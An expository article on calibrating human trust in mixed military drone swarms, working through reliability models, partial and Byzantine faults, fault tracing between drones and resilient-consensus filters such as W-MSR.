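# Trust calibration in mixed drone swarms and other groups of autonomous agents

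## What trust calibration means, and what changes with a mixed swarm

Trust calibration means matching how much a person trusts and uses a machine to how much the machine deserves that trust. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Researchers developed the idea by studying autopilots, ships' navigation equipment and industrial control systems, where one person supervises one machine, or a few machines that each do a separate job. Armed forces now want a single operator to command a group of drones that differ from one another and coordinate among themselves. Nearly every part of the earlier account needs to be re-examined for such a group.

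Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting what the machine offers, checking it, overriding it or leaving it switched off. Lee and See separate the two because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand, because engaging it would take longer than the manoeuvre or because they trust their own flying more. An observer therefore cannot infer trust from behaviour alone.

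In *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, a study of people who fly drones (UAV stands for unoccupied aerial vehicle), Parnell, Fischer and colleagues define trust as a subjective judgement and trustworthiness as an objective measure. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, and it has to be measured for a particular task and set of conditions. A drone that recognises trucks well at noon over open desert may recognise them poorly at dusk over a town.

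Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how much trust it deserves. Over-trust is more trust than the machine deserves, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. In their example of over-trust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of having them.

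Trust can be high but poorly calibrated. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of two to ten agents and found the highest trust score, 73.2, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where task success was lowest at 33.4%. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust score, 38.2. No people took part, so the figures follow from the model's rules. They show that trust and performance can diverge, but not how often they do among real operators.

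Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a drone's recognition rate falls from 95% to 60% at nightfall and the operator's trust barely drops, resolution is poor, even if trust is about right on average. Specificity is how narrowly trust applies to particular functions or times. With functional specificity, the operator can trust the drone's navigation but doubt its target recognition. With temporal specificity, trust follows the machine's current state, not just its long-run average.

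Lee and See name three bases of people's trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works, whether its algorithms suit the situation, and whether the operator can understand them. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present job is the one they had in mind. The bases support one another, since an operator who understands the process can form some expectation about a situation in which the machine has no record. Trust that depends on only one of them tends to be fragile.

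### One operator and one machine

The operator of a single scout drone, a quadcopter with a camera that reports vehicles, flies the same aircraft each time, so every flight adds to one record. The operator also usually learns, eventually, whether a reported vehicle was really there. Parnell and colleagues interviewed six drone operators who had logged between 6 and 400 hours. When they talked about trusting a single aircraft, direct past experience came up more than any other theme. One operator attributed trust to "time on the platform".

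In Lee and See's model, use, feedback and trust form a loop, and the loop can go wrong in either direction. An operator who distrusts a machine leaves it off and so never sees it do well. An operator who trusts it highly may check it less, miss the occasional fault and go on trusting it more. The timing matters too. Trust falls after a fault and, if the fault was a passing one, climbs back over time. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe this, which in its simplest form gives

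T(t) = T\* + (T₀ − T\*) · e^(−t/τ)

Here T₀ is the operator's trust when the machine's behaviour changes, T\* is the level at which trust will settle, and τ is the time it takes for about 63% of the adjustment to happen. A time-series model of this sort accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance in experiments with a simulated plant. The equation describes how quickly trust adjusts, but trust can still settle at the wrong level.

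Some researchers no longer think calibration is a sufficient goal. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a NATO paper, Chiou and Lee (a different Lee) argue that giving people information to calibrate their trust is not enough for complex work, where they must often act on incomplete information however good the display is. They would focus on the relation between person and machine, and above all on "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what a situation calls for and respond usefully. The proposal bears on mixed swarms because it makes the interdependence of unlike agents part of the problem, but it is at an early stage. Chiou and Lee have yet to test their five working criteria with human participants, and they begin with one person and one machine. Calibration is the narrower goal, but experimenters can at least define a mismatch between trust and performance and look for it.

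### Scouts, strike drones and relays

Roboticists use "swarm" for a group whose collective behaviour arises from interactions between its members. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes robots, typically with limited processing power, whose local interactions can produce complex behaviour such as flocking. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) adds that the robots organise themselves without a central controller, each acting on local information. For example, if a dozen drones each follow the rule "stay in radio range of two neighbours and move towards ground that nobody has searched", together they trace a pattern over a valley that the rule doesn't specify. Some researchers use the term more broadly, and *Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms* (2022) also discusses swarms under centralised control.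 For trust, the important features are that the members coordinate with one another and that a person commands them as a group.

Now suppose one operator commands eleven drones. Five are scouts, quadcopters that fly low to search for vehicles and report them. Four are strike drones, which carry munitions and fly to a target once the operator approves it. Two are relays, fixed-wing aircraft that circle high above the valley and pass radio traffic between the other drones and the ground. The operator tells the group to search the ground north of the river, and the drones divide up the work.

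Such a swarm is mixed, or heterogeneous. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between members into behaviour or role, hardware, and operating space (air, ground or water). It uses a similar pairing of a high fixed-wing aircraft with low quadcopters as an illustration. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates physical from behavioural differences, and then distinguishes members that pursue one objective in different ways from members that have different objectives. Physical and behavioural differences can occur together, as they do between a scout and a strike drone. A difference in role alone is awkward for the operator, because two drones with the same airframe look alike but may act differently.

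Some swarms fix each member's role in advance, while others let members switch roles on demand. Joshi and colleagues point out that a swarm can reassign roles that exist only in software, but hardware may tie a member to one job. A scout with a suitable radio could replace a lost relay, but not a lost strike drone, because it carries no munitions.

Joshi and colleagues propose measuring how mixed a swarm is by the average distance between all pairs of members on some attribute. With a distance of 0 between drones of the same type and 1 between drones of different types, the measure for the eleven drones is 0.69, because 38 of their 55 pairs are unlike. Removing one scout raises it to 0.71, while removing both relays instead lowers it to 0.56. The measure works as intended, but it doesn't identify which type the mission cannot do without, which is what matters most to an operator who has just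 lost both relays.

### What changes for the person who has to trust it

With one drone, there is little doubt about what the operator is trusting, but with eleven it could be one member (this scout), a type (scouts in general), the whole group, or the operator and swarm together. Lee and See similarly noted that a person's trust can focus on one mode of a controller, the whole controller, or a group of controllers. Research on trust between people has found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. The definition of calibration also depends on what is being trusted. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) treats it as adjusting trust to individual agents' capabilities in order to decide which agents' opinions to follow in each case. This definition is more useful to an operator whose two scouts disagree about a vehicle than to one deciding whether to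 launch at all. The operator also affects whether the mission succeeds. Hussein and Abbass cite simulated foraging missions in which even simple autonomous swarms outperformed people who controlled the robots' low-level actions, although the people adapted better to unstructured environments. A swarm may therefore deserve trust when left alone but not when an operator intervenes, or the reverse.

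An operator's experience with a swarm is divided among its drones. The six operators whom Parnell and colleagues interviewed had logged 90 hours on average, a figure raised by one operator with far more hours than the rest. Ninety hours is enough to get to know a single aircraft fairly well. Ninety hours with the eleven drones would be logged as 990 drone-hours, but an operator who spread their attention evenly would have given each drone only about eight hours. The five scouts' records are also not independent evidence, because, as Joshi and colleagues observe, whatever affects one of a set of identical agents is likely to affect the others in the same way. If all five have clean records from clear days, the operator still doesn't know how any of them would perform in fog. Feedback is harder to use too. If the swarm misses a missile launcher, the operator may learn that the group failed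 without learning whether a scout overlooked the launcher, a relay dropped the report, or no drone searched that ground.

A group can behave badly even when each of its members is good. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, state that it is difficult to design control algorithms for individual robots that guarantee a required behaviour of the whole swarm. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) concludes that engineers can specify a single robot in the conventional way but need to specify the swarm's behaviour at the level of the swarm.

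Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, consider vehicles that pool their beliefs about, for example, whether a pedestrian is standing at an intersection, when each sees the spot from a different distance and angle. They find that a majority vote does not necessarily raise reliability, and that whether collaboration helps depends heavily on the quality of the group and the rule for combining beliefs. They add that consensus methods usually assume identical agents. In the valley, three scouts behind a ridge could outvote the one with a clear view, even though all four were working as their makers promised. An operator can understand every drone's rules and still fail to foresee this, which weakens process as a basis for trust. It also means that averaging the reliability of the individual drones does not give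 the reliability of the group.

Members also depend on one another. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, gives an example in which one robot held the whole swarm in place because its wheels did not turn, though the rest of it worked. The classic findings on trust come from systems whose parts were independent. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in other, similar controllers, which was correct because those controllers were functionally independent. The scouts, however, depend on the relays. When a relay begins to drop messages, reports from sound scouts arrive late or not at all, and the operator should rely on those reports less until the link recovers. With good calibration, distrust would spread exactly as far as the effects of the fault. This is harder for a person than limiting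 distrust to one drone. It also differs from the pull-down effect, in which an unreliable member lowers trust in reliable ones that still deserve it. The operators Parnell and colleagues studied, none of whom had flown a swarm, already had this sort of worry. They doubted that a swarm would function as a unit, and one wanted to know what everything else would do if something failed.

A swarm's composition, meaning how many members of each type are present at a given moment, can also change. Enemy fire may destroy two scouts, a replacement may come from another maker, or an update may change the recognition software. With three types and zero to five members of each, there are 6³ − 1 = 215 possible compositions, excluding the empty swarm. If some of the scouts come back from the workshop with new software and behave differently from the rest, they are in effect a fourth type, and the number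 rises to 6⁴ − 1 = 1,295. The record of the original eleven drones covers only one of these compositions, and by itself it is little evidence of how the others would perform.

That may be an exaggeration, since many neighbouring compositions probably behave alike and a fifth scout may hardly matter. But someone has to support this with evidence, because losing the only relay also changes the composition by just one drone. The 2018 survey similarly notes that field tests and simulations cover only a particular instance of a swarm's behaviour. The count is also conservative because it ignores damage, weather and which drone has taken over whose role.

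Changes of this kind affect the other bases of trust as well as the record. A scout acting as a relay may be serving a purpose its designers did not intend, so assurances about scouts only partly cover it. Trust also takes time to adjust. If the composition changes faster than the time constant τ in the equation above, the operator's trust will always lag behind, reflecting the swarm as it was before it lost its relay or gained an unfamiliar member.

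### Whether one judgement would do

One could argue that all this is far more than an operator needs, since they only have to decide whether the group will do the task. An officer can send out a platoon without a file on every soldier. Much of a swarm's appeal is that operators don't have to manage its members individually, and it may be able to lose several of them without failing. Hussein and Abbass report research in which people performed better when supervising swarms than when controlling low-level tasks. One operator interviewed by Parnell and colleagues warned against giving people too much information. On this view, making eleven separate judgements of trust would burden the operator, and the judgements would probably be poor.

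Some field evidence supports this. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team that worked in OFFSET, a swarm programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, with a mixed swarm of low-cost ground and air vehicles. Over five large field experiments, the team settled into five human roles. The swarm operator turned the mission plan into tactics for the group. A separate "swarm health engineer" monitored the communications network and the health of individual vehicles, and the operator could ask this engineer to command a single vehicle or look into an error. The operator therefore worked largely at the level of the group, but the engineer still had to make judgements about individual vehicles. The paper is also one team's description of its own practice. It suggests that this division of labour is workable, but it does not test whether operators who worked this way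 trusted the swarm to the right degree.

Whether a single judgement about the whole swarm is enough seems to depend on the choices open to the operator. If they can only launch the swarm or keep it on the ground, only their trust in the whole group can affect the decision. If they can hold back the strike drones while the scouts carry on, or call a relay home, they need to know which part of the swarm is performing badly. Even a single judgement needs evidence, and if a swarm has flown the same task many times with the same mix of drones, its record may be enough. After a few losses and an update, the changed swarm has no such record, so the operator has to work from what they know about each type of drone and how the types depend on one another.

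## Estimating how reliable a mixed group is

A swarm that has just lost drones or received a software update has no track record in its new form, but its members may have individual records. Reliability engineers have a standard way to combine such records to estimate the group's reliability, meaning the probability that it works without failure for a stated time. This probability depends heavily on how many members the task needs, and which ones.

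The most flattering assumption is that one working member is enough. If each of n members fails with probability q, independently of the others, the group fails only when all of them do, so its reliability is 1 − qⁿ. Ten drones that each fail one time in twenty would then be almost impossible to stop. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, reject this assumption, because what a swarm does usually comes from several robots interacting. The robots in their experiments needed at least five working members to travel as a group at all. They propose treating a swarm as a k-out-of-n system, which works as long as at least k of its n members work. If every member has reliability p, the group's reliability is

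R = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = k, k + 1, …, n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n, and each term is the probability that exactly i members work.

Suppose a mission needs at least eight of its ten interchangeable drones to work, and each is 0.95 reliable. The probabilities that exactly ten, nine and eight of them work are 0.5987, 0.3151 and 0.0746. These add up to 0.988, so the group is more reliable than any drone in it. This is roughly what people mean when they say that redundancy makes swarms robust.

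Now fix the roles. The same ten aircraft are six strike drones, three scouts and one relay, and the mission still needs eight: five strike drones, two scouts and the relay. A strike drone cannot do a scout's job, so each type is a k-out-of-n system of its own. The mission succeeds only if all three types have enough working members, so their reliabilities multiply:

0.967 × 0.993 × 0.95 = 0.912

The chance of failure has risen from 1.2% to 8.8%, although no drone has become less reliable. Most of the rise comes from the relay, which has no spare. Adding a second relay would raise the group's reliability to 95.8%, compared with 94.0% for a seventh strike drone and 91.8% for a fourth scout.

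All these figures are based on the assumption that drones fail independently, so one drone's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. Common-cause failures violate this assumption, because a single software defect or jammer can stop many drones together. If something has a 2% chance per mission of stopping every drone, each figure has to be multiplied by 0.98.

| Swarm | What the mission needs | Independent failures only | With a 2% common-cause failure |
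|---|---|---|---|
| 10 interchangeable drones | any 8 | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| 6 strike, 3 scouts, 1 relay | 5 strike, 2 scouts, 1 relay | 0.912 | 0.894 |
| The same with a second relay | 5 strike, 2 scouts, 1 relay | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The member reliabilities, the thresholds and the 2% are invented for illustration, and the results are calculated from them, not measured. Because of common causes, the last column cannot rise above 0.98, however many drones the operator adds.

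Engineers also assume independence in serious safety arguments. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of fewer than one uncontrolled crash per 10⁷ flight hours for a search-and-rescue drone. The drone's navigation has two channels, each failing about once in 10⁴ hours. Squaring that rate gives 10⁻⁸, well below the 10⁻⁷ limit. But if one channel failure in a thousand also disabled the other channel, those shared failures alone would reach the limit.

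Their design also includes rules that are sensible for one drone but awkward for a group. A drone lands when its satellite positioning becomes too imprecise, and flies home when it loses its radio link. If a jammer covered the whole valley, every drone following these rules would land or leave at about the same time, which would be safe but would end the mission. The design is a concept supported by modelling, and Giacomossi and colleagues leave hardware and flight tests to future work.

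### Robots that fail only partly

The k-out-of-n formula treats a failed member as absent. Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined how failed robots affect the ones still working. They used failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers list the ways a component can fail and work out what each failure does to the system. They analysed a swarm of identical robots that stay together using short-range radio, travel to a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill.

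Winfield and Nembrini set six kinds of robot failure against five swarm behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, 9 had a minor effect and 6 were serious. The serious ones all involved a robot that could no longer travel, usually because its motors had failed, but might still be communicating with its neighbours. The neighbours go on treating it as part of the swarm, and since their rule is to stay connected, it holds them in place. Total power loss was the least serious failure for the swarm, because the robot drops off the network and the others drive round it. The analysis is qualitative and covers only a small number of failed robots, which they put conservatively at under 5% of the swarm.

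They also tried a formula that separates the two outcomes:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here p₁ is the chance that a robot becomes an anchor, p₆ is the chance that it fails completely, and N is the number of robots. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the formula gives a reliability that peaks at three or four robots and falls to 0.905 for a swarm of 100, because each extra robot is both a spare and another possible anchor. Winfield and Nembrini warn against reading much into the result. The formula surely underestimates reliability, since it counts the swarm as failed as soon as one robot becomes an anchor, whereas in their simulations the moving swarm sometimes pulled free.

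Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long a group takes to pull free. Their ten e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled laboratory robots, had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect only whether the beacon lit it or another robot shaded it, not the beacon's direction. Lit robots kept slightly further from their neighbours than shaded ones did, and this difference moved the whole group towards the light.

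The experimenters then made robots fail, running each condition ten times, and measured the "self-repair time", the time from the failure until the last of the departing robots escaped the failed one's influence. A failed robot that didn't slow the swarm would have been left behind in 328 seconds on average. The mean was 387 seconds with one completely dead robot and 453 with two. With one robot whose motors were dead but whose signals still worked, the mean was 879 seconds. With two of those, it was 1,279 seconds, and the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. Even in those six, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

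Larger swarms should take longer to recover. In this algorithm the swarm's speed falls as C/√N and its diameter grows as D√N, where C and D are constants. On average the swarm must travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind, so the self-repair time is

t = (D√N / 2) ÷ (C / √N) = (D / 2C) · N

The time a swarm needs to escape one anchor grows in proportion to the number of robots. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so Bjerknes and Winfield put the constant at 87.9 seconds per robot. At that rate, forty robots would need almost an hour, and more of them would fail in the meantime.

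To estimate reliability from this, they assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from two years of records on 13 other robots, and that the swarm can recover as long as no more than a tenth of its members have failed. The modelled reliability falls as the swarm grows, from about 0.9 for 20 robots to 0.5 for 40. If each robot lasted 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 could reach 0.9. *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) cites this work for the finding that partly failed robots can cause problems that adding more robots cannot solve.

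The measurements are good evidence that partial failure can be worse than total failure. The curve for larger swarms is weaker evidence, because these failure trials used no more than ten robots. The one-in-ten threshold also comes from the ten-robot swarm, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that it may not hold for larger ones. The model also assumes that every failure is an anchoring failure.

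It is also unclear how far any of this applies to aircraft. A quadcopter falls if its motors fail. But if a scout lands in a field with its radio still working, neighbours that must stay in range of two other drones could stay near it, as the e-pucks did. That would depend on the coordination rule, so an assessor would have to test for it in each swarm.

### Finding the faulty member

Later work has mostly looked for ways to stop failed robots from doing this damage. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots that steer by sight. They too found that stuck robots act as anchors and that, for a given share of stuck robots, larger swarms seemed to lose their order more easily. This is partly because a moving robot cannot easily tell by sight whether its neighbour is moving, so they had each robot stop now and then to watch the others. With 8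 of 40 robots stuck, the swarm kept a common heading when its robots paused in this way, but failed to move together when they didn't.

An estimate of group reliability has to include the fault detector's own failure rate. When two healthy robots pause at the same moment, each may conclude that the other has broken down. When robots avoided every suspect, the swarm split into groups that went off in different directions. Shefi and colleagues had more success when each robot treated a suspect as faulty only half the time, at random. The swarm then did only slightly worse than it would have with perfect detection.

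In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) found that redundancy was enough when robots could ignore one another, but not when they blocked or depended on one another. He simulated 5, 10 or 20 wheeled robots fetching items for 15 minutes while the motors or sensors of some of them wore out. With ten robots on open ground, each knowing its own position, the robots collected a median of 10 items each without faults, and the healthy ones still collected 9 to 11 when up to 60% of the group had failing motors. When ten robots had to pass through corridors and could find their position only through a chain of neighbours leading back to base, faults reduced the healthy robots' median from 4 items to 0 or 1.

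Those simulations also qualify the finding that a dead robot does little harm. When O'Keeffe had faulty robots shut down on the spot and sent in replacements, the dead robots became obstacles. Healthy robots spent longer driving around them, so they were more likely to fail nearby and make the obstacle bigger. In the corridors, dead robots could stop the work altogether. In nearly all cases, sending a worn robot back to base while it could still drive worked as well or better. In a mixed swarm, that could still do harm if the robot were the only relay.

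Intermittent faults, such as a relay dropping messages for ten seconds in every minute, are harder still. If the relay's record lists it simply as "working", the k-out-of-n figure will be too high. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) reports that there was no earlier method for detecting and recovering from these faults in swarms, and proposes one in which the robots monitor each other through a self-organised hierarchy.

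### Whether mixing types helps

Engineers often propose mixing drone types to protect against common-cause failure, because identical drones share weaknesses. Different sensors can also make up for each other's limits. Joshi and colleagues give the example of ground robots with laser scanners and aircraft with cameras, which together can find their way underground, where satellite positioning is weak. They conclude in their review that mixed swarms are more resilient, but the studies behind that conclusion measure different things, such as task time or the range of surprises a swarm can survive, so their results can't be combined into one estimate of the benefit.

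Mixing makes some members hard to replace. Gharbi and Alrslani (2025), in *Adaptive Trust-Based Fault Tolerance for Multi-Drone Systems*, simulated four farm drones that each did a job the others couldn't: photographing crops, measuring soil moisture, assessing plant health or mapping terrain. They set the chance of a sensor malfunction at 10%, 40%, 0% and 30% respectively, so the drones' average reliability is 0.80. But a task that needs all four drones needs all four sensors to work, and if malfunctions are independent, the probability of that is only 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.378.

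Whether diversity makes a group more reliable depends largely on where the differences lie. If the 2% common cause in the example of ten drones with fixed roles is a defect in the software they all share, the group's reliability is 0.894. If each type instead has its own software, with its own 2% chance of a defect that grounds the whole type, reliability drops to 0.859. Any one of three defects can then end the mission, because no type can fill in for another.

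Variety within a role gives higher reliability. If two relays run the same software, the chance that at least one works is 0.98 × 0.9975 = 0.978. If they come from different makers and their defects are unrelated, the chance rises to 0.995.

Whether a second maker improves reliability also depends on how many drones the mission can spare. Suppose two makers each supply five of ten interchangeable drones, and each maker's software has a 2% chance of a defect that grounds all its drones. If the mission needs only five drones, buying from two makers instead of one raises reliability from 0.980 to 0.991, since either batch might be enough alone. If the mission needs eight, buying from two makers lowers reliability from 0.969 to 0.949, because a defect in either maker's software would make the mission fail.

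These calculations use the same invented figures and also assume that different makers' software fails independently. None of the studies above tests that assumption for swarms. There is reason to doubt it, since two makers may buy the same radio chip or train their recognition software on the same images. A buyer who wants to count diversity as making a group more reliable should therefore ask what the two products have in common.

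### Signs of a bad estimate

The most common error is probably to count surviving drones when the mission depends on surviving functions. In the example with fixed roles, before including common-cause failures, at least eight drones survive 98.8% of the time, but the right eight survive only 91.2% of the time. In about one mission in thirteen, a head count would show enough drones when the swarm could no longer do the job. Giacomossi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having each drone report separately whether its navigation, propulsion and communications are nominal, degraded or failed. A mixed swarm would also need entries for cameras and munitions, because a scout with a cracked lens could still report all three systems as nominal.

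Similarly, a swarm hasn't necessarily recovered just because its radio network has. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) distinguishes recovery of the communication structure from recovery of the swarm's composition and roles. If the relays are gone but the surviving scouts link up with each other, the swarm has recovered its communication structure but not its composition and roles.

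A reliability figure means very little without a time period. If failures arrive at a constant rate and a drone lasts eight hours on average, as Bjerknes and Winfield assumed for their robots, its reliability drops to 0.95 after about 25 minutes and to 0.88 after an hour. With the one-hour figure, the reliability of the ten interchangeable drones is 0.897 instead of 0.988, and that of the ten with fixed roles is 0.721 instead of 0.912.

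Test reports can mislead by making failure look simpler than it is. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) includes fault tests in which failed robots simply stop contributing, and the remaining robots take over searching, relaying and responding. The paper describes these as representative tests and claims no worst-case guarantee. They give some evidence of how a group copes with losing robots, but little of how it copes with a robot that stays in the network and holds the others back or passes them false information.

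Averages over failures need similar care, because they depend on how the failures are listed. Joshi and colleagues define a resilience index as performance under each failure divided by normal performance, averaged over all the failures on a list. In a simple version, performance is 1 if the ten-drone swarm can still do the mission and 0 if it can't. An assessor who lists the loss of each aircraft separately gets 0.9, since only losing the relay stops the mission. Listing one loss for each type of drone (strike, scout and relay) gives 0.67 for the same swarm. The index also gives every failure equal weight, however likely it is.

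Some group failures won't show up in the members' individual records. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on civilian drones, warns that many vehicles operating together create failures that analysis of a single vehicle cannot predict. For example, coordination software that works in simulation can make real vehicles oscillate or lock up. Every drone in such a group could have a clean record, so the k-out-of-n formula would still give 0.988 despite the risk of these failures.

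## Tracing how one agent's fault reaches the others

To find failures that don't show in any one drone's record, an assessor has to follow the information that passes from drone to drone.

The work starts with a list of what each type supplies to the others. For the swarm of five scouts, four strike drones and two relays, the list might begin like this:

| Supplier | What it supplies | Who uses it | If it is missing | If it is wrong |
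|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | Target reports | Strike drones, operator | Strike drones wait, or use an old report | A strike drone flies to the wrong place |
| Relay | Communication | Every drone, operator | Reports arrive late or not at all | A corrupted report may look genuine |
| Relay | Position signal | Scouts, strike drones | Drones gradually lose track of where they are | Every drone that uses the signal misplaces itself |
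| Any drone | Motion cues (its heading, speed and distance) | Its neighbours | Neighbours close the gap or fly on without it | Neighbours turn or slow down with it |

To add a position signal to the example, suppose the drones lose satellite positioning in the valley and work out where they are from their distance to the relays.

For each entry, the assessor supposes that the value is missing, late, wrong or different for different receivers, and then finds out what the receiving drone's software does. The software may discard the value, average it with others, act on it or keep using the last good one. The assessor then repeats the process for whatever the receiver sends out, until a check stops the error or it reaches something that matters, such as the point a strike drone aims for.

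Suppose a relay reports its own position 200 metres too far east. A scout that uses the relay's signal to locate itself gets its own position wrong, and therefore also the position of the vehicle it has just seen. A strike drone receives the scout's report and flies to an empty field. Only the relay is faulty, but its error has spread to two working drones. Sending another scout to confirm the sighting might not help, because that scout would use the same relay and could make the same mistake.

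A missing value can do similar damage. If the relay drops messages for ten seconds, a truck travelling at 40 km/h will move 111 metres in that time, and a strike drone that keeps using the last report will fly to where the truck was. A strike drone that checks the age of a report can wait for a new one.

Motion cues are easy to leave off the list, because a drone may pick them up by watching its neighbours. They also make it harder to trace a symptom to its cause. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, point out that a normal robot may slow down to stay connected to a faulty neighbour. An operator who sees two slow drones can't tell from their speed which one is faulty.

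The list also changes with the swarm's composition. If a scout with a suitable radio replaces a lost relay, it supplies communication as well as target reports, so a fault in that drone can now spread along both links.

### One stuck heading

In many swarm algorithms each member averages its neighbours' values with its own, which brings the group into agreement. Suppose five drones share their headings in this way and each hears all the others. Four are flying north, at heading 0. The fifth is stuck at 90, due east. At every step, each healthy drone takes the average of all five headings:

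x(t+1) = (4 · x(t) + 90) / 5, which gives x(t) = 90 · (1 − 0.8ᵗ)

The four healthy agents turn to 18 degrees, then 32.4, then 43.9. After ten steps they are at 80.3 degrees and still turning towards 90.

The group ends up on the fifth drone's heading because that drone never responds to the others. If it had started at 90 degrees but averaged like the rest, all five would have turned to 18 degrees at the first step and stayed there. Adding healthy drones only delays the result. With ten healthy drones and one stuck, the first step takes the group to 8.2 degrees instead of 18. The group passes 45 degrees at the eighth step instead of the fourth, but it still ends up flying east.

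A drone that keeps taking part but sends wrong or inconsistent information has a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on an attack although some may be traitors, but the fault can be accidental. The stuck drone is a mild case because it sends everyone the same wrong value. Suppose it instead sends a heading of 90 degrees to two of the healthy drones and −90 to the other two. After one step, two are at 18 and two at −18, and further averaging keeps them there, 36 degrees apart. The mean heading of the four healthy drones is still 0, so a display that showed only this mean would not reveal the fault.

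### Dropping the extreme values

A well-known defence is the weighted mean-subsequence-reduced filter, or W-MSR, which LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analysed in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. The designer chooses F, the maximum number of faulty members the filter should tolerate. At each step, a member drops the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own. Then it averages the remaining values with its own, using the designer's weights.

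With F = 1, each healthy drone in the example has heading 0 and receives 0, 0, 0 and 90. It drops the 90, has nothing below its own value to drop, and averages the three remaining zeros with its own. The healthy drones therefore stay on heading 0 for as long as the fault lasts. The filter also works against a drone that sends 90 to some neighbours and −90 to others, because each receiver drops the value it gets from that drone.

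The filter keeps the healthy drones within the range of their starting values, but it doesn't identify the faulty one, and a wrong value inside that range can still shift the result. Suppose the four healthy drones start at 0, 4, 8 and 12 degrees. With equal weights and F = 1, they agree on 6 degrees by themselves, but on about 8.3 if a fifth drone is stuck at 12. The error is small and can't exceed the spread of the healthy drones' starting values, but the operator would see no obvious outlier.

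The guarantee also requires enough links of the right kind, a condition LeBlanc and colleagues call (F+1, F+1)-robustness. It applies when at most F members of the whole network are faulty and each faulty member sends all its neighbours the same value. For any two groups of members that don't overlap, either every member of one of the groups must hear from at least F+1 members outside its own group, or at least F+1 members across the two groups together must do so. Faulty members that send different values to different neighbours require a stricter condition.

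An ordinary count of connections does not always reveal this. Suppose eight healthy drones form two teams of four, and each drone hears everyone in its own team and one partner in the other. The network would stay connected if any three drones dropped out. But if one team is at heading 0, the other is at heading 40, and F = 1, each drone sees only one value that differs from its own and drops it. The teams never agree, even though no drone is faulty. The network fails the condition because no drone hears from two members outside its team.

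Five drones that all hear one another easily meet the condition. In a mixed swarm, meeting it may depend on the relays. Suppose the scouts and strike drones exchange headings only with the two relays, and the relays also hear each other. With both relays, the network meets the condition for F = 1. With only one it doesn't, so losing a relay can remove the protection even though every surviving drone remains in contact. A direct check examines every pair of groups, which is 86,526 pairs for eleven drones. A computer can do that quickly, but the number of pairs roughly triples with each added drone, and the result can change whenever drones move out of range.

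The choice of F is another weakness. If a common-cause failure leaves a second of the five drones stuck at 90 degrees, each healthy drone drops one 90 and averages in the other. The three healthy drones turn to 22.5 degrees at the next step and continue towards 90.

### When the odd one out is right

W-MSR treats extreme values as suspect, which is reasonable when all the drones have the same camera and the same view. But it can discard a correct value, just as a majority vote can overrule the only scout with a clear view.

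Suppose the five drones are looking for a vehicle hidden under netting. Only the fifth carries a thermal camera, and it has found the vehicle due east, so it correctly sends heading 90. The other four have ordinary cameras, don't see the vehicle and keep to heading 0. With F = 1, each of them discards the 90 and keeps flying north.

The four drones receive the same numbers as they did when the fifth was faulty. Any fixed rule that uses only those numbers will therefore respond the same way in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. To tell the cases apart, the drones need some information besides the headings.

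The filter can also make the specialist abandon its own finding. If the fifth drone runs the same filter with equal weights, it drops one of the four zeros and averages the other three with its own 90. Its heading changes to 22.5 degrees, then 5.6, then 1.4. Plain averaging would have worked better if the specialist had held its course, because the other four would have followed it east.

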